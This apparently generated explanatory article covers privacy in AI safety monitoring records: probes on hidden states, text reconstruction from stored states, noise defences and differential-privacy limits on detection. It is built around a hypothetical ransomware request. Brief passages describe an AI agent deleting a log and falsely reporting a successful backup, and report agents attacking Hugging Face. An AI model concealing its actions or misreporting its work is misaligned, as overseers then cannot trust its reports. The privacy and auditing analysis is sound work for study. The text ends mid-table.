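# Privacy and detail in monitoring data for AI safety audits

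## What monitoring records contain and who may read them

Companies that offer large language models to the public keep monitoring records of what people ask the models and what the models do in response. Auditors, who may be employees or outsiders, read these records to judge safety, looking for people who misuse a model and models that misbehave. A record can be as detailed as a full transcript or as sparse as a weekly total. Auditors can learn more about what happened from a more detailed record, but it also exposes more about the user to anyone who reads it.

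Suppose a freelance technician who looks after a small veterinary clinic's computers asks a chat assistant to help with a script for nightly backups. The conversation runs to about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Early on, he apologises for answering slowly and mentions that he has chemotherapy on Tuesdays. Around the 1,400th token, he asks how the script could encrypt every file at the clinic and delete the backups, so that the staff would need a key that only he holds. This harmful request takes up about 40 tokens, or 2% of the conversation, and he then goes back to the backup schedule.

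### From the transcript to a weekly count

The table lists the records that this conversation could leave, from most to least detailed. The sizes are for Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta whose hidden states hold 8,192 numbers each and whose vocabulary has about 128,000 entries.

| Record | What the conversation leaves |
|---|---|
| Full text | 2,000 tokens, or about three pages |
| Hidden states | about 16 million numbers for a single layer |
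| Token probabilities | 2,000 numbers, or about 256 million with the full list for each step |
| Sparse features | about 100,000 values, if 50 features are active per token |
| Probe scores per token | 2,000 numbers |
| Score per conversation | one number |
| Weekly count over all users | one more in the total, or no change |

The provider already has the full text, because the model needs it to answer. Auditors want it so they can settle disagreements. Someone who reads the harmful passage in context can check whether the technician said earlier that the clinic hired him to test its defences.

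Hidden states come from the model's own working. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes one vector of numbers for each token; that vector is the hidden state. Since the model reads in order, the state for the 1,400th token depends on that token and on the 1,399 before it, so a state saved from the harmful passage may also carry traces of the remark about chemotherapy. Nobody needs to save every layer. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, worked with layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. The case for saving hidden states at all is that auditors rarely know in advance every kind of harm they will want to look for. With the states on file they can train a new detector next year and run it over this year's traffic. (The text would allow the same, at the price of running the model again.)

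The model uses the last layer's hidden state to assign each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A provider can save all of these probabilities or only the probability of the token that actually followed. In the example, an auditor would look first at the probabilities of the opening tokens in the assistant's reply to the harmful passage, which show whether the model only narrowly refused. Very improbable tokens in a user's text can also point to the near-gibberish strings that some attackers use to try to get past a model's safety training.

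Sparse features are an attempt to make hidden states readable. They come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a hidden state into units of which only a few are active at a time. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) describes a version in which an encoder maps the hidden state to a much longer list of values, one per feature. A rule keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero, and a decoder uses what is left to rebuild an approximation of the original state. People can often name a feature by what it responds to. One might respond to file encryption and another to cancer treatment. These names help an auditor understand the reason for a flag, but they also mean that anyone who scans the list of active features could learn of the technician's illness without recovering a word he wrote.

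A probe is a small classifier that reads hidden states and outputs a score for one property, such as harmful content. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. They collected hidden states from a middle layer for conversations with known labels and adjusted the probe's weights until its outputs matched the labels. The simplest probe, a linear one, multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the products. It adds very little computation because the model has already computed the hidden states. Scores for each token show the auditor where to look. In the example, they would form a flat line with a bump near token 1,400.

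To score the whole conversation, the provider has to combine the 2,000 token scores into one, which is called pooling. McKenzie and colleagues considered several methods, including the mean, the maximum, the last token's score, and the highest average over any short run of tokens. If each of the 40 harmful tokens scores 0.9 and every other token scores 0.05, the mean is 0.067 and the maximum is 0.9, so only the maximum would trigger an alarm set at 0.5. But the maximum would also trigger the alarm on a harmless conversation in which a single token scores 0.9, such as "kill" in "kill the process". The maximum is also not enough for some judgements, because whether an interaction is high-stakes often depends on context from every part of it, as McKenzie and colleagues point out.

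Gao (2026) stresses in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that operators deploy a score together with a pooling rule and a threshold, applied to a unit such as a message or a whole task. The false alarm rate depends on the unit. If a probe raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless messages, and the errors are independent, then a harmless task of ten messages sets off at least one alarm with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

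The weekly count is the number of conversations, over all users, whose pooled score passed the threshold. It doesn't help an auditor find the technician, but it can show, for example, whether requests for ransomware rose after the release of a new model, or whether an alarm that used to fire a thousand times a week has stopped firing.

### Readers and harms

The provider's safety staff have the most direct access to the data. They can usually match a flagged conversation to an account, and their decisions can have serious consequences for its owner. TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree* reports that an automated flag sent a Florida woman's conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to human review; the company contacted the police, and she now faces charges. Access needs limits even within a company. *How frontier AI companies could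 implement an internal audit function* (2025) weighs internal auditors' need for access against the security risk of letting more people near sensitive assets.

Outside auditors are fewer, but their numbers should grow. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such auditing as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, warns that without deeper access outsiders may soon find it hard to verify claims about loss of control. From January 2028, Illinois will require independent compliance audits of frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to MINT Research's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The newsletter also reports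 a complaint from Carly Tryens, of the auditing institute AVERI, that such rules require privacy and security in audits but offer little guidance on how to achieve them.

Thieves and people with a court order may also read monitoring records, though the records were not made for them. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* that in January 2026 a US district judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs to the news organisations and authors suing it for copyright infringement. OpenAI had wanted to search the logs by keyword and produce only the conversations that touched on the plaintiffs' works. The court required the whole sample, and counted the removal of identifying details and an existing protective order among the safeguards for users, which a thief would not provide.

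How much a record reveals depends partly on what else its reader has. A record of sixteen million numbers means little to someone without the model that produced them. Safety staff can run the model and look up the account, while an outside auditor may be able to do neither. A thief may have only the file, but can run a copy of the model if it is open-weight.

The most obvious harm is a reconstruction attack, in which a reader recovers the technician's sentences from hidden states or another record that does not contain the words themselves. A record can also expose sensitive information when the wording stays hidden, for example by showing that the conversation touched on chemotherapy.

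Even an aggregated record, such as a count, average or summary over many tokens, conversations or users, can reveal that a particular person's data went into it. Suppose the provider breaks the weekly count down by account, and the clinic's account has three users and one flagged conversation. If two of the users were on holiday that week, anyone who knows this can work out that the third, the technician, wrote something the probe scored as harmful. This is membership inference, the harm that differential privacy addresses most directly. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one unit of data can change the probability of any output.

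### What a user wants and what a model wants

No record contains intent, which is what a user or a model is trying to bring about, so auditors have to infer it from a sequence of actions. Brundage and colleagues distinguish the risk of intentional misuse by people from the risk of unintended behaviour by a system, such as pursuing a wrong goal.

The technician's intent is hard to judge from the 40 tokens alone because, as Kramár and colleagues note, harmful requests about hacking closely resemble common and valuable requests from people who defend computers. The passage could come from an extortionist or from a careful contractor who wants to rehearse a ransomware attack with the clinic's consent, and most of the evidence that would distinguish them lies outside it. An earlier mention of a signed agreement would count in his favor, as would asking how to restore the files before asking how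 to lock them. A separate conversation three days later about collecting a payment anonymously would be strong evidence against him, but only for an auditor whose records link the two conversations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* acknowledges that the company's existing checks for customers with that arrangement assess each interaction separately, and describes a newer system that looks across related ones.

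Suppose the technician has let the assistant run commands on the clinic's machines, and it deletes a log file nobody had mentioned. The model's intent matters more here than the technician's wishes. The deletion looks like tidying up if the assistant then reports accurately, but like concealment if it follows a failed backup and the assistant reports that the backup succeeded. A weekly count would show one failure, one deletion and one report, but not their order. OpenAI gave Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt more than a thousand unredacted transcripts for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which sought to understand why OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

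Gao argues that hidden states do not offer a shortcut to intent, even though they come from inside the model. A hidden state is a fixed function of the text that the model has read. Anyone who holds all of that text could in principle compute the state, so it adds no information about what will happen beyond what the text contains. A probe can make that information much easier to find, which is a good reason to use one, but a high probe score is not evidence of a hidden purpose. The argument also implies a limit on the privacy loss, because hidden states cannot contain more about the conversation than the transcript does.

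### Four decisions behind one record

A provider that says "We monitor with probes" leaves most of its monitoring system undescribed. One provider might run a probe on every token, store only the score for the conversation, delete it after a month, and show safety staff the scores above the threshold. Another might run the same probe, store all 2,000 token scores for years, and let nobody see them without a court order. Both compute the same scores, but they differ in what they store, how long they keep it and who sees it, so the technician's exposure differs too.

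People often treat these decisions as one, especially when discussing zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider does not keep prompts and responses after processing a request. This arrangement limits storage, but the provider can still compute anything it likes while the request is in memory. OpenAI's developer documentation distinguishes customer content, such as prompts and responses, from metadata derived from it, such as classifier outputs. As worded, the exclusion from OpenAI's abuse logs applies to customer content. According to the documentation, prompt caching, which saves repeated work, may also keep encrypted key/value tensors (intermediate values that the model computes from its hidden states) for up to 24 hours.

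Who sees the output is a separate decision. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's 30-day data retention for business customers of two of its models with an OpenAI design that would send OpenAI only a narrow safety signal. Both depend on software that examines the conversation, so the technician's 40 tokens could set off an alarm in either case.

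An auditor needs enough detail to tell the extortionist from the contractor. The central question is how much detail that takes and what privacy guarantee is still possible for a record that detailed.

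## Proofs about how much text a hidden state gives away

Because hidden states contain no words, a provider might hope to store them under looser rules than a transcript. They cannot contain more information about a conversation than its transcript, and recent proofs address whether they contain less.

### The injectivity theorem

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that the function from a prompt to its last token's hidden state is "almost surely" injective. Where this holds, no other text the model can read produces the same final state as the technician's conversation. If he had written "Thursdays" instead of "Tuesdays" near the beginning, the state almost 2,000 tokens later would be different, if only slightly.

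The theorem applies to decoder-only transformers, the standard design for chat models. The vocabulary and maximum prompt length must be finite, as they are in any real model. Every operation inside the model must be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. The developer must draw the model's initial parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) at random from a distribution with a density, such as a normal or uniform one. Training must then consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

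"Almost surely" refers to the random draw of the initial parameters. With probability one, the draw leads to a model that distinguishes all prompts, not just most of them. Models that confuse some prompts still exist, but the draw has zero probability of leading to one. An engineer could build one deliberately by giving two vocabulary entries the same embedding, the vector that represents a token before the first layer. The model could then not distinguish prompts that differ only in which of those two entries they use.

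The proof starts with two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic because the model's operations are. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as sin *x* is zero only at isolated points. (Some older models use an operation called ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero. It is zero on half the number line, so the argument fails for it.)

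So it is enough to find one setting of the parameters at which the two states differ. If the prompts end in different tokens, switching off everything except the embeddings makes the final states differ. If the prompts differ only earlier, one can point an attention head, a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, almost entirely at the first place where they differ. The parameters at which these two prompts produce the same state therefore have zero volume, and a random draw misses them with probability one. The same is true for all prompts together, because there are only finitely many pairs.

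Nikolaou and colleagues show that training does not move the parameters to values that cause a collision, because a step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of parameters but cannot flatten a region that has volume into one that has none.

This theorem concerns the last layer, but monitoring probes often read a middle one. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) shows that the argument also works at each layer, and for the widely used training method Adam. The proof does not cover some common training shortcuts, such as low-precision updates.

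Both proofs also treat states as real numbers with unlimited digits, whereas computers round. In Llama-3.3-70B, a state is 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each, or 131,072 bits. Specifying one token out of 128,000 takes about 17 bits. Beyond roughly 7,700 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible states, so some prompts must share a state. But nearly all of those prompts would be gibberish, so this does little to protect the privacy of real conversations.

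Searches for collisions, where two real texts produce the same hidden state, have found none at ordinary precision. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, in several models. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and compared another 343 billion pairs per model. Von Strauss rounded the stored states and found no collisions at 8 bits per number. At 4 bits, which leaves 16 possible values for each number, he found 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts. Because a colliding pair still narrows the text to two candidates, a provider can round states to save storage but cannot rely on rounding for privacy.

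### Recovering the text one token at a time

If only one prompt produces a given hidden state, that state can be used to identify the prompt. Someone who suspects that the technician wrote a particular text can run it through the model and check whether the states match. Without a suspected text, they have to search for one that matches.

Nikolaou and colleagues call their search algorithm SIPIT. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three words, "encrypt", "restore" and "files", and each hidden state holds two numbers. A user writes "restore files". An attacker has a copy of the model and the stored states for both positions, (0.2, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.3).

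| Position | Text the attacker tries | State the model computes | Stored state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | encrypt | (0.7, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.9) |
| 1 | **restore** | **(0.2, 0.9)** | (0.2, 0.9) |
| 1 | files | (0.5, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.9) |
| 2 | restore encrypt | (0.1, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.3) |
| 2 | restore restore | (0.4, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.3) |
| 2 | **restore files** | **(0.6, 0.3)** | (0.6, 0.3) |

At the first position, only "restore" produces the stored state, so the attacker keeps it and tries each word in the second position, without ever trying a text that begins with "encrypt". For a text of *T* tokens and a vocabulary of *V* entries, the search takes at most *T* × *V* trials. The technician's 2,000 tokens would take at most 256 million trials, whereas the number of possible texts of that length has more than 10,000 digits.

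In practice SIPIT needs far fewer trials, because it uses gradients to guess which tokens would bring the computed state closer to the stored one. On GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, it recovered all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long and some of them random strings, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order took over an hour. On a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered all 50 test prompts, each 10 tokens long, in about nine minutes each, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token. At that rate, recovering the technician's conversation would take more than a day on a single GPU. SIPIT can also recover text from stored states that contain errors, as long as each error is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates at that position.

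The theorem concerns a single hidden state, but SIPIT needs the states at every position of one layer. It also needs a way to compute a state for each candidate token, and a copy of the model's weights is enough for that. The slower version, which tries tokens in random order, could also work through an interface that returned the hidden states for any text the attacker submitted. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the final state alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a later study of gradient-based recovery, also starts from the states at all positions.

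A provider that saves one layer's hidden states for the whole conversation therefore gives anyone with the model everything SIPIT needs. If the provider saves only the states of the 40 harmful tokens, SIPIT can't start, because the attacker can't compute candidates for the 1,400th token without the 1,399 tokens before it. Each of the 40 states still identifies all the text up to its token, including the remark about chemotherapy, but SIPIT can't extract that text.

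Other methods can recover part of a text from a single state. *Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) trained an adapter that turns a last-token state into input for a second language model, which then writes its best guess at the original. It recovered about half the tokens in 16-token passages from Wikipedia. Word overlap with the original, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from about 0.60 for 8-token passages to 0.36 for 64-token ones, though the guesses preserved the general topic better. In a long conversation, however, the most sensitive part may be a passing remark rather than the topic. The longest passages tested had 256 tokens, so the results don't show whether a reader could recover a remark made more than a thousand tokens earlier.

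Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that a company that stores hidden states is in effect handling the user's own words, and should have the same data protection duties as it does for the prompt. Their experiments support this well when the record includes the hidden state for every token. For a single state from a long conversation, their conclusion rests on the theorem, and nobody has yet shown that recovering the text is practical.

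### Adding noise to a stored state

The provider could add random noise to each state before saving it. SIPIT still works when the noise is very small, so the provider would have to add substantial noise, which may also spoil the record for the auditor. In the single-author preprint *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) looked for a level of noise that protects the user and leaves the state useful.

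Bell considers a provider that adds Gaussian noise, or random draws from a normal distribution, to the numbers in the state. The noise can be larger in some directions than in others. To measure the damage, Bell puts the noisy state back into the model, runs the remaining layers, and compares the next-token probabilities with the original ones using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is measured in nats and is zero if the probabilities are the same, growing as they become more different. The utility budget *K* is the largest average divergence the provider will accept. For scale, Bell describes a change of 5.29 nats in Mistral-7B as enough to make its prediction essentially random.

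The attacker has the noisy state and a list of candidate prompts that includes the right one. The attacker computes the clean state for each candidate and picks the prompt whose clean state is closest to the noisy one. A naive attacker uses ordinary distance, while an informed attacker knows how the provider shaped the noise and gives less weight to the noisiest directions. The informed attacker is the better test, because employees, auditors or thieves who can read the records may also be able to read the settings of the software that made them.

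Bell proves that for any Gaussian noise within the budget, there is some possible difference between two states whose squared size, in units of the noise, is at least

ρ²*d*/(2*K*).

Here *d* is the width of the model, the number of values in a hidden state, and *K* is the utility budget. The symbol ρ limits how much the difference between the two states may affect the model's prediction. For small differences, moving from one state to the other changes the prediction by at most about ρ²/2 nats.

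The bound depends on *d* because the noise budget is spread over *d* directions. If the directions are rescaled so that equal noise does equal damage in each, the budget limits the total variance of the noise to 2*K*. At least one direction therefore has a variance of at most 2*K*/*d*. Two states that differ by ρ in this direction have a squared separation of at least ρ² divided by 2*K*/*d*, which is the bound. A wider model has more directions, so the same budget allows less noise in its least noisy direction.

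With ρ = 1 and a budget of 1 nat, the bound for GPT-2 Small (width 768) is 384, so the two states are about 20 standard deviations of noise apart. For Llama-3.3-70B (width 8,192), the bound is 4,096, and the states are 64 standard deviations apart. An informed attacker choosing between two such states would almost never be wrong.

The bound describes the worst case, and Bell points out that it allows for differences that may not occur between any two real prompts. It also relies on an approximation of the damage that is accurate only when the noise is small. The proof therefore rules out a guarantee for every possible pair of states, but it doesn't show how often an attack on real prompts would succeed.

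Bell tested 1,536 noise settings across 32 combinations of model and layer in five models. Attackers had to pick the right prompt from 50,000 candidates. Bell counted utility as moderate if the model's most likely next token stayed the same at least half the time, and privacy as moderate if the best attacker found the right prompt at most half the time. None of the settings achieved both, although the privacy standard is lenient. None passed even when Bell lowered the utility requirement to 20%. At 10%, three settings passed, all in early layers of GPT-2 Small.

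In Mistral-7B, Bell tested a defence that confined the noise to 128 of the 4,096 directions, chosen because noise there does little damage to predictions but greatly disturbs ordinary distances. The naive attacker succeeded only 7% of the time, compared with 93% to 95% for other kinds of noise that did the same damage to predictions. The informed attacker succeeded 100% of the time at every noise level, because it could ignore the 128 noisy directions and compare the clean ones. The noise needed to reduce the naive attacker's success to 7% also damaged predictions by about 7 nats, which left the state of little use for prediction.

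Only one kind of noise protected the prompt in all 32 combinations. It alters every number in the state, and alters the numbers that matter less to the model's predictions more. At a high setting, the best attacker found the right prompt at most once in a thousand attempts in each combination. But this noise did too much damage to count as moderately useful.

Those attacks used one state per prompt. Bell also trained a decoder to rebuild 32-token passages from GPT-2 Small's layer 6 states for every token in the passage. Bell trained the decoder separately against each type of noise.

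| Noise added to the states | Passages recovered exactly | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 99.8% |
| Equal in all directions | 22.6% | 95.3% |
| Larger where the model is less sensitive | 0% | 1.1% |

With equal noise, most of the recovered passages contain at least one mistake, but the decoder still gets about 95% of tokens right. Counting only exact matches would greatly overstate how well this noise protects privacy, since a reader could easily make out a remark about chemotherapy. Under the strictest noise, the decoder recovers only 1.1% of tokens. These may just be common words, because Bell did not test what the decoder would guess without a hidden state.

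A separate decoder that saw only one clean state per prompt recovered 7.8% of the tokens but did not recover any prompt exactly. Bell describes SIPIT as rebuilding a prompt from a single state, but Nikolaou and colleagues do not claim that.

An auditor also needs a different kind of utility from the one Bell measures. A linear probe reads only one direction of the hidden state, so it would still work if the provider left that direction free of noise and added enormous noise to all the others. But the state would then be useful for little else, and the provider might as well save only the probe's score. A detector that auditors train later might need any direction, so the noise would have to be small in all of them, which would also let the attacker see the state clearly.

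Bell's experiments cover one layer at a time, prefixes of 32 or 64 tokens, and models of up to 14.8 billion parameters. Noise would probably protect a full monitoring record less well, because the technician's remark can affect the state of every later token. If the provider adds fresh noise to each state, a reader gets more than a thousand noisy views of the remark and may be able to average out some of the noise. However, the proof covers only Gaussian noise, so another way of blurring states might do better. Bell tried one alternative, a variational bottleneck, which learns to compress the state into a noisy summary. None of its 44 settings achieved both moderate utility and moderate privacy.

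### A model designed for noisy records

Bell proposes solving this by changing the model. A split-memory transformer divides each hidden state into a narrow trunk and a wide memory, and computes its final prediction from the trunk alone. Information can pass freely from the trunk to the memory, but it returns through a gate that is almost closed when training starts. After training, the predictions depend mostly on the trunk, while most of the differences between prompts lie outside the directions that matter for prediction. The provider can then add heavy noise outside those directions, which hides the differences between prompts and does little damage to the predictions.

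To measure the benefit, Bell compares the best-shaped Gaussian noise with noise that is equal in all directions, against an informed attacker and when both degrade predictions equally. In an ordinary model of about 90 million parameters, the best-shaped noise was only 1.1 to 1.3 times better. The highest figure in any existing model was 9.3 times, while a split-memory model with a trunk of 64 numbers out of 768 reached 21 to 33 times. Bell reports that the new design combines moderate utility with moderate privacy, which none of the 1,536 settings did.

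It is also a much worse language model. Its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose from 4.23 nats to between 5.80 and 6.08, depending on the version. This means it typically gave the correct token a probability about five to six times lower. The penalty widened from 1.18 to 2.15 nats across models from 30 million to one billion parameters. The privacy benefit also varied a lot by chance, with three training runs of the same size giving 9.9, 16.5 and 32.4. Bell trained all of these models on a fixed amount of text and does not treat the penalty as final. But a provider can't add this design to a model it already has, and few would train a worse model to make its hidden states safer to store when they could delete the states instead.

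### Averages of hidden states

A provider could also save only an average of the hidden states. No published proof or experiment appears to address whether someone can still recover text from an average over many tokens or users, though existing results give some idea of what to expect.

An average of the hidden states over one conversation may well identify that conversation. The average of real-analytic functions is also real-analytic, so the main step in the injectivity proof would still work. Completing the proof would require showing that, for every pair of different prompts, at least one parameter setting gives different averages. Even then, SIPIT would not work on an average, because it has to match one position at a time. But a reader with a list of suspected texts could compute the average for each and look for a match.

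Averaging over users hides more. If a million conversations each contribute their last hidden state, replacing one conversation moves the average by a millionth of the distance between the old state and the new one. Among the 100,000 prompts that Nikolaou and colleagues ran through Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two were 0.62 apart in the last layer. Swapping one for the other would move the average by 0.00000062, which is below their collision threshold of 0.000001. Most prompts lie further apart, so a provider could not rely on rounding to hide every change. A reader who knew every contribution except the technician's could also subtract the others and recover his hidden state, apart from rounding errors, and differential privacy has to hold even against this reader.

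## What differential privacy guarantees, and what detection it rules out

A reader can subtract everyone else's data from an average because the average is exact. Differential privacy prevents this by requiring randomness in whatever the reader sees. Suppose the provider counts the users whom its probe flagged this week and adds a random number before anyone reads the count. A reader who knows the probe flagged 40 other people and sees 41.3 can't tell whether the probe also flagged the technician or the random number was 1.3.

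### The definition

Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, give the standard definition. A randomised procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring datasets *D* and *D*′ and any set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one unit of data, such as everything one user wrote. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the technician's data can make any output at most 1.11 times as likely as it would be without him. The factor is 2.72 at ε = 1, 148 at ε = 5 and about 22,000 at ε = 10. The inequality also holds with *D* and *D*′ swapped, so his data can't make any output less likely by more than the same factor.

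The term δ allows for rare failures, which can be severe. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US standards institute NIST, describe a procedure that picks one of *n* people at random and publishes that person's complete record. It can satisfy the definition if δ is above 1/*n*. A service with a million users therefore needs a δ far below one in a million. The calculations below set it to zero. (NIST published the final guidelines in March 2025.)

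The guarantee covers only what the technician's own data reveals. If the counts showed that most ransomware requests come from people who maintain computers for small clinics, a reader might suspect him even if he had never used the assistant. Near and Darais stress that differential privacy does not prevent this kind of inference.

A procedure without randomness can't satisfy differential privacy except in trivial cases, as Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025) point out in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*. So releasing an exact count or a transcript doesn't satisfy it for any finite ε.

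### Tokens, conversations and users

A reader who wants to know which of two things the technician wrote is usually comparing many tokens at once, and the ε values of those tokens add up. A provider could choose its noise so that each token has a strict guarantee, such as ε = 0.1, and the guarantee for all the tokens together would still be weaker.

| What the reader wants to learn | Tokens that differ | Total ε |
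|---|---|---|
| One word | 1 | 0.1 |
| The remark about chemotherapy | about 10 | 1 |
| The harmful passage | 40 | 4 |
| The whole conversation | 2,000 | 200 |
| A user's history | 100,000 | 10,000 |

A factor of e^10,000 has more than 4,000 digits, so the guarantee is meaningless for a user's history. Accepting a small δ allows tighter ways to add up the ε values, but in the worst case the total is still in the hundreds.

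Near and Darais consider the unit of privacy more important than ε in many ways. They imagine a customer who buys 610 of the 632 spiced lattes that a coffee stand sells in October. Noise that hides a single purchase does not hide whether he bought fewer than 30 or more than 200.

A provider would struggle to keep even the promise about tokens for hidden states, because each word also affects every later state. If the remark about chemotherapy comes 100 tokens into the conversation, it affects about 1,900 stored states. With noise at ε = 0.1 added to each state, the total ε for the remark could reach 190 instead of 1.

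Near and Darais recommend the user as the default unit of protection. A provider can also limit how much each user contributes per day, but this protects only a single day's activity, and the technician may mention his Tuesday appointments every week. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a system for summarising chatbot use, protects one conversation at a time, so a regular user's total privacy loss grows with every conversation.

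Text also makes it hard to say whose data a unit contains. Near and Darais give the example of an email in which one person describes another. If the technician pastes in a vet's message about her divorce, a guarantee for him as a user covers the message only as part of his data. If the vet's name appears in three colleagues' conversations, no guarantee covers what those conversations reveal about her in combination. A provider that sells to businesses could make the whole clinic the unit, but this would require more noise, because one clinic can change a count by more than one person can.

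### The limit on detection

An auditor who sees only differentially private output faces the same limit as a thief. Let *S* be the set of outputs that would lead the auditor to accuse the technician. Let *D* be the data with his harmful conversation and *D*′ the same data with a harmless conversation in its place. Then Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] is the true positive rate of the auditor's test and Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] is its false positive rate. Putting these into the definition gives

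true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

This step doesn't depend on how the test works, so the limit holds even for an auditor who has unlimited computing power and knows what everyone else wrote. Annamalai and colleagues state the result as two constraints on the two kinds of error. These constraints are equivalent to the definition of differential privacy, so no test can violate them unless the provider gives up the guarantee.

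If the auditor accepts a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test catches the technician at most 0.27% of the time at ε = 1 and 14.8% of the time at ε = 5. Among a million users, a 0.1% false positive rate means about 1,000 false accusations. If 40 of the users are real offenders, the auditor can expect to catch at most 0.1 of them at ε = 1 and about six at ε = 5. Accepting more false positives does not make the test useful. At ε = 1, a false positive rate of 10% still limits the true positive rate to 27%, and the test would falsely accuse about 100,000 people.

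So a record with a strict guarantee for each user can't also identify individual offenders. An auditor who has to find the technician needs information that the guarantee doesn't cover.

A looser guarantee may still be worth having, because some secrets are much harder to guess than others. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, start from the probability *p* that a reader would guess correctly without seeing the output. With the output, and δ = 0, the probability is at most

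e^ε*p* / (1 + (e^ε − 1)*p*).

The table applies this to three guesses about the technician. The starting probabilities are illustrative.

| Guess | Without the output | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether his data is in the record | 50% | 73% | 99.3% | 99.995% |
| That he is having chemotherapy | 1% | 2.7% | 60% | 99.5% |
| The exact wording of a sentence | 1 in a billion | 3 in a billion | 148 in a billion | 0.002% |

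At ε = 10, the guarantee no longer restricts an auditor who accepts 0.1% false positives, and it still protects the exact wording. But it offers almost no protection for the chemotherapy, which a reader can ask about in a yes-or-no question. A provider could choose such a value only if it worries about reconstruction attacks and not about sensitive facts.

These are upper limits, and a real system may reveal much less. Swanberg and colleagues mention models trained with noise that have withstood the best reconstruction attacks even with ε between 100 and a billion. They also warn that better attacks could overturn such results, but not a proven limit.

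### Lone offenders and campaigns

The limit weakens quickly when several accounts work together. To get from a dataset with five harmful accounts to one in which all five are harmless, one can change the accounts one at a time. Each change multiplies the probability of an output by at most e^ε, so the five together have a factor of e^5ε. With ε = 1 per user and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the auditor could detect the group up to 14.8% of the time, the same as for one user at ε = 5. For six accounts the limit is 40%. For seven it comes to more than 100%, so it no longer binds. (The constraint for swapped datasets still caps the rate at 99.9%.)

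This property, called group privacy, means that a per-user guarantee hides a lone offender but allows a large campaign to be detected. An auditor may still miss a group of seven. If the probe normally flags about 40 users a week, the count will often vary by six or more by chance, so seven extra accounts could easily look like normal variation, though two hundred could not.

Innocent groups lose protection in the same way. If seven employees of a clinic write about the same robbery, a record with ε = 1 per user may reveal the robbery. Swanberg and colleagues note that, in general, the standard guarantee breaks down when people's records are correlated, because one person's information then has more influence than the noise was designed to hide. If the provider treats each account as a user, someone with one account for work and another for home has a guarantee of only ε = 2 without knowing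 it.

### A weekly count among one million users

Suppose a provider has a million users and publishes how many of them its probe flagged each week. One user can change each count by at most one, and this maximum is called the count's sensitivity. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal describe the usual method, which adds to the count a random number from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical with a sharp peak at zero. The distribution's scale is the sensitivity divided by ε, and its standard deviation is about 1.4 times the scale, so at ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4.

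But a user whom the probe flags every week appears in 52 counts a year, and for that user the yearly total is ε = 52. To promise ε = 1 for the whole year, the provider can give each week 1/52 of the budget. The noise in each weekly count then has a standard deviation of about 74.

Both versions use what Near and Darais call the central model, in which someone trusted holds the exact data and adds noise to the result. In the local model, each user's device adds noise before sending anything. The simplest method is randomised response. At ε = 1, each device reports its flag truthfully with probability 73% and reports the opposite with probability 27%. If the probe has flagged 40 users, the provider can expect about 268,960 positive reports, nearly all of them false. It can subtract the expected number of false reports and rescale the rest, but the estimate has a standard deviation of about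 960.

Would an auditor notice a rise from 40 flagged users one week to 60 the next?

| Noise | What ε = 1 covers | Standard deviation of one count | Does a rise of 20 show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central, full budget each week | One user's data for a week | 1.4 | As well as in the exact counts |
| Central, budget split over 52 weeks | One user's data for a year | 74 | No |
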